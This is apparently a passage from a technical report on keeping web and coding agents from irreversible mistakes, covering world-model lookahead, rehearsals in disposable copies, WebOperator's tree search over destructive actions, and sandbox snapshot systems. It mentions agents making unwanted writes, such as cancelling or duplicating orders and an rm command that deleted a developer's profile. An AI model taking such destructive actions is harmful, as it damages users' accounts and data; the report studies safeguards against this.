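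To test how much of WebDreamer's gain came from choosing among several candidate actions, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the actions directly, without predicting their results. This improved only slightly on the policy alone. The quality of the predictions also mattered. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, as the world model, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, slightly below the policy alone. Training the same model on 3.1 million interactions with web pages raised success to 21.9%.

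### Mixed results in 2026

WebDreamer did not improve success with every model. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran it on VisualWebArena with the newer Qwen3-VL-Plus, and it solved 22.7% of tasks, the same as the policy alone. Their own system, WAC, also resamples actions using the verifier's feedback when no predicted result scores well enough. This raised success to 24.5%, or four more of the 233 tasks. With GLM-4.5V, however, WebDreamer raised success on a 56-task subset from 21.4% to 33.9%. Like OS-Oracle, WAC executes an action anyway when it reaches its limit.

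The most encouraging results come from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), which argues that a prediction is useful only if it distinguishes one candidate action's result from another's. During training, the world model describes the result of an action. A second language model must then use only this description to tell the real next page from the page that a different action led to from the same starting page. The world model receives a reward when the second model picks correctly.

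On new examples, descriptions from the trained 8-billion-parameter model led to the right page 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for WebDreamer's trained world model and 49.4% for GPT-4o, which is no better than the 50% expected by chance. On WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o as the policy, the success rate was 13.9% for the policy alone, 21.8% when GPT-4o chose among five of its own candidates, and 28.5% when it also read the predicted results. Choosing among candidates therefore added about 13 successes across the 165 tasks, and reading the predictions added about 11 more.

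In the same paper, predictions from an earlier world model, WebWorld, had a mixed effect. A Qwen2.5-7B verifier choosing the better of two actions was right 77.6% of the time without predictions, 75.6% with WebWorld's, and 80.1% with the newer world model's. WebWorld's predictions did help on the stricter measure, where the verifier has to prefer the right action to all four wrong ones.

World models that predict the next screen as an image have done worse on phones. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested one that writes the next screen as HTML and one that generates a screenshot. On two sets of recorded phone tasks, both lowered the share of correct steps for all four agents, by up to 8.6 percentage points. On one set, GPT-5.6's share fell from 59.8% to 58.2% with the HTML model and 57.9% with the screenshot model. Results on live AndroidWorld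 tasks were mixed. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 54.5% of tasks alone, 56.3% with the HTML model and 53.6% with the screenshot model, differences of one or two tasks.

A frequent fault, which Yu and colleagues call the *identity shortcut*, was to predict a screen much like the current one even when the real screen changed a lot. This is bad in a world model meant to prevent damage, since a deletion will look harmless if the prediction shows almost everything still in place.

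One alternative to simulating results at run time is to train a model to predict a compressed representation of the next screen, then use it only to score actions. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 27.7% to 40.2% on AndroidWorld. A version trained only to score actions reached 36.4%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on prediction.

More information about the predicted result can also make the agent's choice worse. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for Microsoft Office that first describes in words the change an action would cause, then draws the next screenshot. Giving four agents the drawn screenshot raised their task scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Adding the description lowered all four scores, two of them to below the agents' scores without a world model. Guan and colleagues suspect that the text and the image sometimes contradicted each other.

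### A "Cancel" button on two sites

Suppose a user has ordered an ink cartridge and asks an agent to find the price of express delivery without changing the order. The agent opens the delivery options, reads that express delivery costs $9, and then has to leave the page, which has two buttons, "Save" and "Cancel". On one shop's site, "Cancel" closes the delivery options, but on another, a button with the same label in the same place cancels the order.

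The policy proposes clicking "Cancel" because in most dialogs that button closes the dialog and changes nothing else. The world model has learned from similar pages, so it predicts that the dialog will close and the order will stay as it was, and the verifier gives this result the top score. The prediction is correct on a site where the button works this way. If the button instead cancels the order, the prediction is wrong and the click cancels the order, even though the verifier's judgment of the predicted page was sensible.

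Running more simulations may not help. If 19 out of 20 predict a closed dialog and score 1, and one predicts a cancelled order and scores 0, the average is still 0.95. Under a more careful rule, the agent would look for evidence before acting, for instance on the shop's help pages, whenever any simulation predicts a loss. But that rule doesn't help if none of the simulations predicts the cancellation.

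The policy and the world model were both wrong because they had the same gap in knowledge. Suppose the policy proposes a wrong action on 10% of steps, and tests show that the world model makes 20% of wrong actions look right. If the two models' errors are independent, wrong actions get through on 2% of steps. Now suppose half of the policy's wrong actions come from gaps in knowledge that the world model shares. The world model makes all of those actions look right, along with 20% of the rest, so wrong actions get through on 6% of steps.

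WebDreamer seems especially vulnerable to this, since GPT-4o does all three jobs in its main version. A separate world model can still make the same mistakes as the policy. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions by theirs. Of these, 42% included something made up, such as products the shop didn't sell, and 26% were wrong about how part of a page worked. In one example of the second kind, an agent types a new search term without deleting the old one. The world model predicted that the right products would appear, which made the policy's mistake look like a good action.

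New information can correct a shared mistake that another simulation can't. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the world model tutorials retrieved from outside sources. If a tutorial for the second shop explained its "Cancel" button, the world model could predict the cancellation. Further training WebDreamer's world model on interactions with each VisualWebArena site raised success from 21.9% to 23.2%. Such training can teach the model what a particular button does, but only if someone has already clicked it.

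Accurate predictions also may not be why agents become safer. *SafePred* (2026) reports that predicting the consequences of actions made computer-use agents safer, with world models of several sizes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that predictions were unreliable for safety-critical risks, and that some of the safety gains remained even after the researchers altered the predictions. Any text about consequences may make the policy more cautious. That could be useful, but it wouldn't help an agent tell one "Cancel" button from the other.

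### Looking further ahead

One-step lookahead misses harm that appears later. An agent might switch off an account's backups, which changes one setting, then delete a folder three steps after that. Simulating the whole sequence could expose the danger, but the predictions become less reliable with every step. If the simulator predicts each step correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step simulation is entirely correct 51% of the time and a five-step simulation 33% of the time.

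Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so the errors are not independent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small one-step errors compound in this way. In the "Cancel" example, the world model might next predict that the order page lists the cartridge as on its way, and then that the agent reports the $9 price. The three predictions are consistent with each other, but the order no longer exists after the first click. A longer simulation can therefore make a wrong action look better supported without adding any evidence.

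Gu and colleagues compared simulations of one, two and three steps on 100 live-website tasks. All three beat the policy alone, but one step worked best. In the longer simulations, GPT-4o tended to generate helpful next actions that weren't available on the predicted page. Every candidate action then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores no longer separated good candidates from bad ones.

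Simulations drift faster in some environments than in others. *From Word to World* (2025) found that multi-step simulations had a consistency of 91% to 96% in three structured text environments but drifted in more open-ended ones. Mei and colleagues found that language models were good at recognising the immediate next state of a computer but much worse at planning full procedures. *DynaWeb* (2026), which trains web agents partly on simulated browsing, limits each simulation to five steps for this reason.

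Real observations reduce the drift, and WebDreamer gets one after every action because it starts each new simulation from the actual page. But if the agent clicks "Cancel", the new page corrects the world model's prediction about the order only after the order is gone.

### Rehearsals and emulated tools

A *rehearsal* runs the action for real somewhere that doesn't matter, such as a disposable copy of the environment. The result is then an observation, although of the copy. There are several ways to get a result in advance, and they differ in what produces it:

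| Method | What produces the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A world model | How this particular site or program behaves |
| Emulated tool | A language model that generates the tool's output | The same, plus files or records that the model invents |
| Dry run | The real tool, with its changes switched off | Errors that occur only when the tool makes the change |
| Test account | The real service, with artificial data | Problems specific to the user's own data |
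| Disposable copy | The real program, in a copied environment | Anything outside the copy |

ToolEmu, a 2023 framework for testing agent safety, uses a language model to generate the outputs of tools. The agent issues a real command and gets a reply in the right format, but no program runs. Researchers can then see what an agent would do with a banking tool, for example, without connecting it to a bank.

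*SWE-World* (2026) combines real and simulated execution for coding agents. The agent reads and edits real files, while a language model generates the output of running the code. The files are real because a language model might invent files or their contents, which could mislead the agent catastrophically. Generated output is useful for training and testing agents with fewer resources, but when it is used to check an irreversible action beforehand, it can be wrong like any other prediction.

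In a dry run, the tool reports what it would do. For example, the file-copying program `rsync` has a `--dry-run` option that lists the files it would transfer or delete. This is much better evidence than a prediction, because the program itself works out the list from the actual folders. But many tools have no such option, including `rm`, the command that deleted a developer's user profile, and websites rarely offer a dry run for their buttons.

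Testing an action in a disposable copy doesn't require built-in support from the tool. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which takes a snapshot of a coding agent's container, runs the proposed shell command and records which files it changes, while withholding the output from the agent. If a verifier approves, the system keeps the new state and releases the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In a test run of the misspelled `mkdri` command, the verifier would find one text file where there had been many, so it wouldn't have to predict how the shell handles a failed command in the middle of a line.

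*TClone* (2026) does something similar for computer use. It copies a running desktop, so an agent can try several sequences of clicks from the same browser page and keep the copy where one worked.

A rehearsal is safe only if the copy contains everything the action affects. TClone can copy the browser that shows the delivery options, but the order is stored on the shop's server. If the copied browser is still connected to the shop, clicking "Cancel" there cancels the real order. If it is disconnected, the click fails and the agent learns nothing about what the button does. CAPER disables the network to prevent such real effects, but it still records any attempt to connect, including the destination and the files the program had read beforehand. A verifier can therefore detect an attempted upload before any data leaves.

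Even an exact simulation doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try actions in exact copies of games, indoor navigation tasks and robot tasks before acting. Average success fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the models to simulate before each action made the results even worse. Inaccurate predictions can't explain the failures, because the copies were exact. Many agents got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. These tasks are quite different from web browsing, however.

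In a separate test, agents answered questions about images with the help of simulations from a video model. They often used a simulation to confirm their first guess, which could make them more certain of a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing explanations and comparing each with what the agent has observed. For the "Cancel" button, the agent would simulate both a closed dialog and a cancelled order, then look for something on the real page that fits only one of them, such as small print about refunds.

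## WebOperator: tree search on websites where some actions cannot be undone

*Tree search* tries actions on the website itself, not in a simulation, and goes back if they don't help. Each page the agent reaches is a node in a tree, each action is a branch to another page, and a program decides which branch to try next. WebOperator, a tree-search agent from December 2025, tries to recognise actions it can't undo. It delays them, and after taking one it no longer relies on the pages it saw before.

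### Resetting and replaying

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) used a *best-first search*, which always continues from the highest-scoring page. GPT-4o judges screenshots of each page on the same scale as WebDreamer (0, 0.5 or 1), and the page's score is the average of 20 judgments. The agent tries up to five actions from the best page and adds the resulting pages to a queue. After examining 20 pages, it goes to the best one it has found.

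The search raised GPT-4o's success on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a limit of five pages and 37.0% with a limit of 20. Success levelled off at about 30% when the same scorer was used to choose among complete attempts.

The program returns to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

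Suppose one branch of the search buys an ink cartridge on a real shop's site. Going back to the home page doesn't cancel the order, so every other branch continues from an account with an order in it. The agent can reach the confirmation page only by buying the cartridge, so each time the search replays its actions to return there, it places another order. A deletion causes a different problem, because the replay may need to click on a record that no longer exists. The scorer can't prevent any of this, since it rates a page only after the agent has reached it.

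Koh and colleagues acknowledged that in real use the search would have to exclude actions that cannot be undone, and suggested detecting them with a classifier or hand-written rules; WebOperator uses rules.

### What WebOperator tries first

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WEBOPERATOR*, distinguish two kinds of state. *Temporary* state exists only in the open page or browser window, such as the scroll position or the text in an unsent form. *Persistent* state includes the data on the server, cookies and the browser's local storage. They then sort actions into four types:

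- **Safe** actions change only temporary state, such as scrolling or following a link.
- **Destructive** actions change persistent state.
- **Terminating** actions end the task, usually with an answer.
- **Invalid** actions would cause an error, such as clicking a disabled button.

"Destructive" therefore means roughly what this report calls a write. Paying for a cartridge is destructive, and so is putting it in the basket, even though the agent can take it out again. The category depends on whether the search can still rely on earlier pages, not on how much harm a mistake would do.

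On each new page, GPT-4o proposes up to three actions, using prompts that differ, for example, in how much history they include. Before any action runs, a program discards invalid proposals and GPT-4o scores the rest against a checklist, as Web-Shepherd does. The program merges equivalent proposals and adds their scores, so two proposals scored 0.4 become one scored 0.8 and outrank a different action scored 0.5. Adding scores treats agreement as evidence that an action is right, although proposals from one model often share mistakes.

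WebOperator adds the surviving actions to a queue, which can include actions from pages the agent has already left. It normally takes the safe actions first. It holds terminating actions until the search has found a set number of them, and destructive actions until no safe actions are left.

The published pseudocode makes an exception to the rule that safe actions go first. The program may take a destructive action while safe ones remain if the queue exceeds its limit, initially four actions, or contains more than one destructive action. Each destructive action the agent executes lowers the queue's limit by one, down to a minimum. After a set number of destructive actions, the program prioritizes ending the task over executing another.

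### Checking the control, then the request

WebOperator has to recognise a destructive action before it runs in order to put it off. Its *label check* uses only the type of control and the text on it. Clicking a link, a checkbox or a button with a label such as "Back", "Search", "Refresh" or "Export" counts as safe. Clicking any other button counts as destructive unless the button is disabled or opens a pop-up. Pressing Enter after filling in a field also counts as destructive, because it often submits a form.

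This simple rule would flag the "Cancel" button on both shops in the previous section. It would miss "Cancel" if a shop had made it a link, and it would also miss a checkbox on a settings page that saves each change immediately. According to the pseudocode, no action counts as destructive unless the user is logged in, so the label check would not flag an order that the agent places as a guest.

The *request check* runs after the action and examines the requests the browser sent to the server. GET requests normally just retrieve information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. This check would probably detect the guest order and the saved setting, but only after the shop had received the order and the setting had changed.

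Request types are also an imperfect guide to whether an action changes data. Many sites send searches or usage statistics as POST requests, and some links change data through GET requests, such as a link that unsubscribes a reader from a newsletter. Even when a POST request is meant to change data, the server may reject it. In one of WebOperator's failed runs, the agent repeatedly submitted a forum post and got a server error each time.

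In the WebArena experiments, the request check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the label check flagged. The rest were false alarms, which do less harm than false blocks because WebOperator postpones flagged actions instead of rejecting them. But the 37% figure doesn't measure how many destructive actions the label check missed, which matters more for preventing damage.

A trained model could replace the label check. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,939 actions from 193 websites, which people labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk, while deleting an account or sending an email is high-risk. The leading models at the time recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model raised the share it recognised from 20% to 76%, so it still missed about one in four.

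### A new root after each write

Once WebOperator confirms a destructive action, it makes the resulting page the new root of the search tree, discards all earlier pages, and empties the queue.

It does this because the program stored those pages and scored their actions before the change. "Add to basket" may have deserved a high score when the basket was empty, but not when the right cartridge is already in it. Replaying a path from the old root could also now lead to a different page or repeat the write.

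*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes a website test generator with a similar rule. The generator can backtrack through menus, tabs and unsent form entries, but it treats buttons such as "Save", "Submit" and "Send" as commit points and replans rather than backtracking past them.

### Rehearsing the way back in a second tab

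Between destructive actions, WebOperator often needs to return to a page it has left. It first looks for the nearest *checkpoint* on the path to that page. A checkpoint is a page whose address differs from that of the page before it and whose content stays the same after a refresh. It then opens the checkpoint in a second browser tab and replays only the remaining actions, such as scrolling or filling in a field, which is much faster than replaying everything from the start.

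During the replay, the program compares the page in the second tab with the observation it stored on the first visit. It checks that the control needed for the next action, such as a particular link, still exists with the same label, role and state, and that the elements around it are similar. It does not require an exact match, because prices and advertisements change. If either check fails, the program closes the second tab, drops the action from the queue and continues from the original page. Otherwise, it closes the original tab and continues in the new one.

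Systems differ in how much of a page they restore or compare. In *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), a rollback returns the browser to a page's address. *SynWeaver* (2026), which generates tasks and trajectories for web agents, compares the addresses of two pages and then their text with all digits removed. It can also compare images if the text doesn't match. Removing digits lets two pages match when only a price or date has changed, but it also makes "Quantity: 1" and "Quantity: 2" look the same.

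### A small search through one write

Suppose a user asks an agent to put one black ink cartridge in the basket and report the total price with express delivery. The table shows a possible search, with invented scores and letters for pages.

| Agent is on | Actions in the queue | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| A: search results | A: "Value pack" link (safe, 0.6); A: "Black cartridge" link (safe, 0.5) | "Value pack" |
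| B: value pack | B: "Add to basket" (destructive, 0.7); A: "Black cartridge" link (safe, 0.5); B: "Delivery information" link (safe, 0.2) | "Black cartridge" |
| C: black cartridge | C: "Add to basket" (destructive, 0.9); B: "Add to basket" (destructive, 0.7); B: "Delivery information" link (safe, 0.2); C: "Reviews" link (safe, 0.1) | "Add to basket" on C |
| D: basket | D: "Delivery options" link (safe, 0.8); D: "Checkout" button (destructive, 0.6) | "Delivery options" |

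On page B, adding the value pack has the highest score, but the program puts it off because safe actions remain. The best safe action is on page A, so the program opens A in a second tab, confirms that the "Black cartridge" link is still there, and clicks it.

On page C, the queue contains two destructive actions, so the exception applies. Assuming the program then takes the highest-scoring action, it adds the black cartridge. The browser sends a POST request, and the basket becomes the new root. Pages A, B and C disappear from the tree along with the three unused actions, so the search can't return to B and add the value pack as well.

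In this case, the delay prevented a mistake. If the search results hadn't included a link to the black cartridge, the agent might eventually have added the value pack. WebOperator would have made the basket the new root in the same way, with the wrong item in it. The agent could then have removed the item only by proposing the removal as a new action. If the button had placed an order, the search would have continued from an accurate record of the site, but the order would have remained.

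### 54.6% on WebArena

With GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. It completed 24.4% with a limit of five steps and 42.7% with a limit of ten. About 40% of the successful runs backtracked at least once, and fewer than 3% did so five times or more.

Dihan and colleagues compare this with other tree-search agents that used GPT-4o. Koh and colleagues' system scored 19.2%, *Branch-and-Browse* 35.8% and WebPilot 37.2%. The comparison doesn't establish Dihan and colleagues' claim that their search design explains the difference. The other figures come from the original papers, and WebOperator has advantages unrelated to search, including reworded instructions and examples from a database of earlier runs on the same websites. On a smaller set of tasks, WebOperator's basic agent solved 47.7% without search.

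The paper calls 54.6% the state of the art, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists a 2025 result of 61.7% for a specialised system. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports higher scores for more recent agents, 71.6% with Gemini 3 Pro and 71.2% with GPT-5. On the newer benchmark *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the two best agents, one using GPT-6.1 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5.5, both reached 62.3%.

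WebOperator also completed 63.6% of 129 tasks on real websites, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. Many of these tasks were on sites such as arXiv, Wolfram Alpha and Google Search, where an agent mostly looks things up, so the results are weak evidence about how well WebOperator handles writes.

### Which parts helped

The team measured each part's contribution by adding the parts one after another and testing each version on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite. The numbers of tasks solved are calculated from the published percentages.

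| Version (each row adds to the one above) | Tasks solved | Success rate | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposed action at a time | 74 | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Impossible and invalid actions removed | 83 | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several varied candidates, duplicates merged | 85 | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Plain tree search | 80 | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Handling of destructive actions, checkpoints | 80 | 51.6% | 27.1 |
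| Better choice of the next action | 91 | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Rehearsed return in a second tab | 93 | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Plain tree search solved five fewer tasks than the version without it, and recognising destructive actions didn't make up the loss. The largest gain came from taking an action's type and the state of the search into account when choosing the next action. This suggests that knowing which actions are destructive is mainly useful for deciding when to take them. Rehearsing backtracking in a second tab added only two solved tasks.

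Some of these differences could easily be chance. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a GPT-5.5 agent on all 165 tasks. One version solved 20 tasks that the other failed, and failed 14 that the other solved. The net gain of six tasks was not statistically significant. Their manual review also found 9 to 14 successes per version that the automatic evaluator had counted as failures.

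By that standard, neither the loss of five tasks nor the gain of two is reliable. The gain of 11 is more convincing, although its significance depends on how many tasks changed in each direction, which the totals don't show.

The results for individual sites are also a reason for caution. When the team added checkpoints and the handling of destructive actions, solved forum tasks rose from 8 to 12 out of 19, while solved map tasks fell from 16 to 12 out of 26. The map site is read-only, so the handling of destructive actions can't explain the drop. Either the checkpoints caused it, or a difference of four tasks is within the normal variation between runs.

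The complete system solved ten more tasks than the simple agent in the second row, and it generated 3.6 times as many actions. That may be worthwhile if the only downside is more computing. On a real account, the extra exploration also gives the agent more chances to click something that the label check wrongly classifies as safe.

### How safe is the recovery?

Dihan and colleagues state that rehearsing in a second tab prevents unintended side effects, and they describe it as a reliable backup when the checks miss a destructive action. The second tab does protect the page in the original tab, so the agent still has that page if the replay fails.

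The second tab doesn't protect the account, because it uses the same login and server, so a click in it can change the real account. Suppose a shop has a "+1" link that adds another cartridge through a GET request. The label check allows the click because the element is a link, and the request check allows it because it sends a GET. If the search later replays that click to return to a page, the shop adds another cartridge. The comparison may then detect the wrong quantity, but closing the tab doesn't remove the cartridge.

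The order of operations makes this more likely. The paper's text describes a comparison before each replayed action, but in its pseudocode the program executes an action and then compares the result with the stored page, so the first replayed action runs before any comparison.

A page can also match even when something on the site has changed. The comparison covers the next control and its surroundings, so it could succeed on a product page even if an earlier click had changed the user's delivery address. The search would then continue with an address the user didn't choose.

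Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. WebOperator meets none of these conditions when it places an order on a shop's site. It stores what the page displayed, not the shop's database. The agent cannot restore that database, and the shop has already received the order.

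The experiments measure how many tasks the agent completed. They don't test the safety claim directly, because they don't count the unwanted changes the agent made along the way or how often a rehearsal repeated a write. The paper acknowledges that its rules can miss unusual destructive actions, and that every attempt to go back may fail on sites that change a lot. Failing to go back is fairly harmless, because the agent can continue forward.

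The request check would be more useful if it ran before the request reached the server. A browser can hold an outgoing request, so a verifier could in principle inspect each POST first, much as CAPER does with a shell command's attempts to connect. Such a check would catch the guest order but not the "+1" link. It would also interrupt many harmless searches, and the verifier would still have to judge the order without seeing its result.

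## Sandbox snapshots: what they restore and when they help

WebOperator can save what a shop's page displayed, but not the state of the shop itself. Coding agents, by contrast, usually work in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that belongs to whoever runs the agent, so a system can save the whole machine and restore it after a mistake. In early 2025 this was too slow and unreliable for Zainullina and colleagues to use. Some systems can now do it in milliseconds, but in an October 2026 experiment, agents solved more tasks by starting again.

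### What a saved state has to contain

Suppose an agent is repairing a web shop's software. It has installed a missing package, edited two files, started the shop's server and worked out why a test fails. To continue from this point later, a system needs four things:

- the files, including installed packages and any database outside the code folder
- the running processes, such as the server and its workers, and the links between them
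- the contents of those processes' memory, such as the prices the server loaded when it started
- the agent's own context, meaning what it has read, tried and concluded

Many systems save only some of the files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWE-agent and OpenHands, two frameworks for coding agents, reset the code with the version-control program Git, which doesn't affect running processes. If the agent raises a price from $10 to $12, restarts the server and then resets the code, the file contains $10 again but the server still charges $12. The agent might spend many steps looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Restoring only the processes causes the opposite problem, because the server then has its old memory but newer files.

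A system can avoid the mismatch by copying the original files back, restarting everything and replaying the agent's earlier actions. In Dong and colleagues' measurements, this took 14.2 seconds per restore. Replaying the actions took about half of that time, and copying the files took only 4%.

### Saving only what changed

DeltaBox is much faster because it saves only the changes since the last snapshot, which are usually small. Dong and colleagues found that an average step in a coding agent's tree searches changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

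DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers. To take a snapshot, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it, which receives all later changes. To restore a snapshot, it switches back to the earlier stack, so it doesn't have to copy anything.

To snapshot memory, DeltaBox uses `fork`, a standard operating-system call that duplicates a process. The two processes share their memory, and the system copies a part of it only when one of them changes that part. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen and forks it again when the agent needs to return to that state. It also writes a copy to disk with CRIU, the tool that Zainullina and colleagues had rejected, in case it later has to discard the frozen duplicate to free memory.

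The files and memory in a snapshot have to come from the same moment. DeltaBox therefore takes snapshots only between actions, and after a restore it doesn't let the agent continue until both are in place.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with two systems that save a whole virtual machine, E2B and CubeSandbox, on coding tasks from SWE-bench:

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
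| DeltaBox, from the frozen duplicate | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, from disk | 10.83 ms | 9.29 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |

The 10.83 ms doesn't delay the agent, because DeltaBox does this work while the agent waits for its language model. Saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of total time with DeltaBox and 39% to 51% with the other systems.

The frozen duplicate works only if the agent's process has a single thread and no child processes when the snapshot is taken. If a test server is running, DeltaBox has to restore from disk, which could take longer than 9 ms for a large server. DeltaBox also doesn't save files outside its managed task folder, so it could miss a database stored elsewhere on the machine.

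*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also covers some state outside the sandbox. For state inside the sandbox, it combines CRIU with a file system that can take snapshots without copying files. CRIU can limit a snapshot to the memory that has changed, but after a restore it normally has to make one full copy first. This is a serious drawback in a tree search, which restores constantly. Planarian marks all restored memory as unchanged, so the next snapshot can be small. With 8 GB of memory in use, this made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times faster.

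Guo and colleagues report that taking a Planarian snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the completion time on nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added less than 3% and full snapshots added 59%.

Faster snapshots help less when the agent spends most of its time waiting for a language model. In a tree search, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole search took only 9% longer. An ordinary snapshot may be fast enough for an agent that makes slow model calls and rarely returns to an earlier state.

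### What the agent should remember

The two systems treat the agent's context differently. If the agent's program runs inside the sandbox, DeltaBox restores its context along with everything else, so the agent continues as if the later steps had never happened. That suits a tree search, where a separate program keeps track of which branches have failed, but an agent working alone could easily repeat the same mistake.

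Planarian keeps the agent's context after a rollback. It describes the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts from that point, and the agent's software adds this description to the context. Otherwise, an agent that remembers installing a package would assume that the package is still there. The description also lets the agent learn from the failed attempt, but the failed action stays in the context, and small models tend to repeat it.

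### How much of the 2025 problem remains

Zainullina and colleagues objected to restoring containers mainly because CRIU could break the links between processes, and because replaying commands was slow and could end in a different state. The newer systems largely avoid the second problem, since they don't need to replay the agent's work.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first one more directly. The system, from NVIDIA, runs the container on a program that imitates the Linux kernel. That program keeps its own records of every process, ID number and internal connection, so it can copy them together with the files and memory. The system needs neither administrator rights nor changes to the computer's real kernel. In a test with chip-design software, copying a running session took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for the previous method.

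Containers in general can therefore no longer be called non-serializable, although a container run with ordinary Docker tools still may be. DeltaBox and Planarian still rely on CRIU when several processes are running, so some of the reliability concerns could still apply to them. A restored container can also behave differently because time has passed. For example, if a snapshot contains a login that was valid for an hour, the login will have expired by the time the snapshot is restored the next day.

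### Fresh attempts against saved states

In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) tested whether going back to a saved state solves more tasks than starting again. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose sandboxes they used, and both expected snapshots to solve more.

The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly cheap model, on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Each method had five trials per task, with a budget of one million tokens per trial. In the *retry* method, the agent made three fresh attempts. In the *branching* method, the system saved snapshots during an agent's first run and ranked them by signs of progress, such as file edits and test runs. It then restored promising snapshots and started up to two new agents from them. These agents had the restored machine but not the first agent's context.

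Retrying succeeded in 17 of the 25 trials and branching in 6, and retrying did better on each of the five tasks. Graviet and Shah had fixed the tasks and the procedure beforehand, and the result is easier to believe because it goes against the interests of a sandbox company. But there were only five tasks, and the model solved all of them some of the time.

In four trials, the first run failed but an agent that started from one of its snapshots succeeded. These trials seem to account for four of branching's six successes, which would mean that the first runs solved only two of 25 trials. The retry method had 17 successes with three attempts per trial, so each fresh attempt must have succeeded about a third of the time if the attempts were independent. A large part of the gap between the two methods therefore probably arose before the system restored any snapshots.

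### Why branching lost

Two of the four reasons Graviet and Shah give for the result concern the token budget. The first run and the later branches share it, so a first run that gets too little produces poor snapshots, and a branch that gets too little stops before it has finished. A new agent also has to use tokens to work out what the previous one was doing. In one trial, a restored agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, whereas a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11.

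The other two concern the saved states. A snapshot preserves mistakes as well as progress. When one contained plausible but wrong code, the new agent often worked around it instead of questioning it. The system was also bad at judging which snapshots were worth another attempt. Early versions counted installing a package, or merely claiming to have finished, as strong evidence of progress.

Poor selection is the most damaging of these problems, because a larger budget doesn't solve it. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 40% of the time. A continuation from a snapshot uses half as much of the budget and succeeds 60% of the time if the snapshot is sound, but never if it contains a hidden mistake. The system picks one snapshot, which is sound half the time, and starts all its continuations from it.

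| Budget, in fresh attempts | Success with fresh attempts | Success from one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 42% |
| 2 | 64% | 49% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |

Continuing from the snapshot is slightly better at first, but it can never succeed more than 50% of the time, because any mistake in the snapshot carries over to every continuation. If the system picked a sound snapshot 90% of the time, the last figure in the table would be 90% and branching would be clearly better. Starting from several different snapshots would also help, as long as they don't all contain the mistake.

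If a system restores the snapshot from just before the first error a step-level verifier flags, it may not go back far enough. The judges in AgentProcessBench often misplaced the first error, and those in *Auditing Failure Attribution* tended to flag errors several steps late. If the mistake is in step 12 and the verifier flags step 20, restoring the state before step 20 keeps the mistake. Restoring the state before step 5 undoes it and only means repeating seven good steps. When the error's location is uncertain, the system should therefore usually go back further than the verifier suggests.

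Choosing which snapshot to restore is easier when failure is obvious than in a coding task, where the agent may not find out for a long time that an early edit was wrong. Guo and colleagues let an agent play simple video games and return to one of Planarian's saved states when a round ended, such as when its character died. It scored 15 times as high as an agent without snapshots in Mario, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Rollback doesn't explain the whole gain, because taking snapshots without restoring them also raised the scores somewhat, perhaps by changing the timing of the game.

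### When the progress is in a database

Graviet and Shah also tested how much of the machine a system needs to save. For extract-elf, one of the five Terminal-Bench tasks, the useful progress was in the code. New agents succeeded in all four trials when they started from a saved code diff (a list of changes to the files) or from replayed commands. Agents that started from full snapshots of the same task often ran out of budget.

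They then built a task in which the important progress was in a database outside the code folder. All agents had 200,000 tokens left, but they started from different states:

| Starting point | Trials solved |
|---|---|
| Original state | 0 of 5 |
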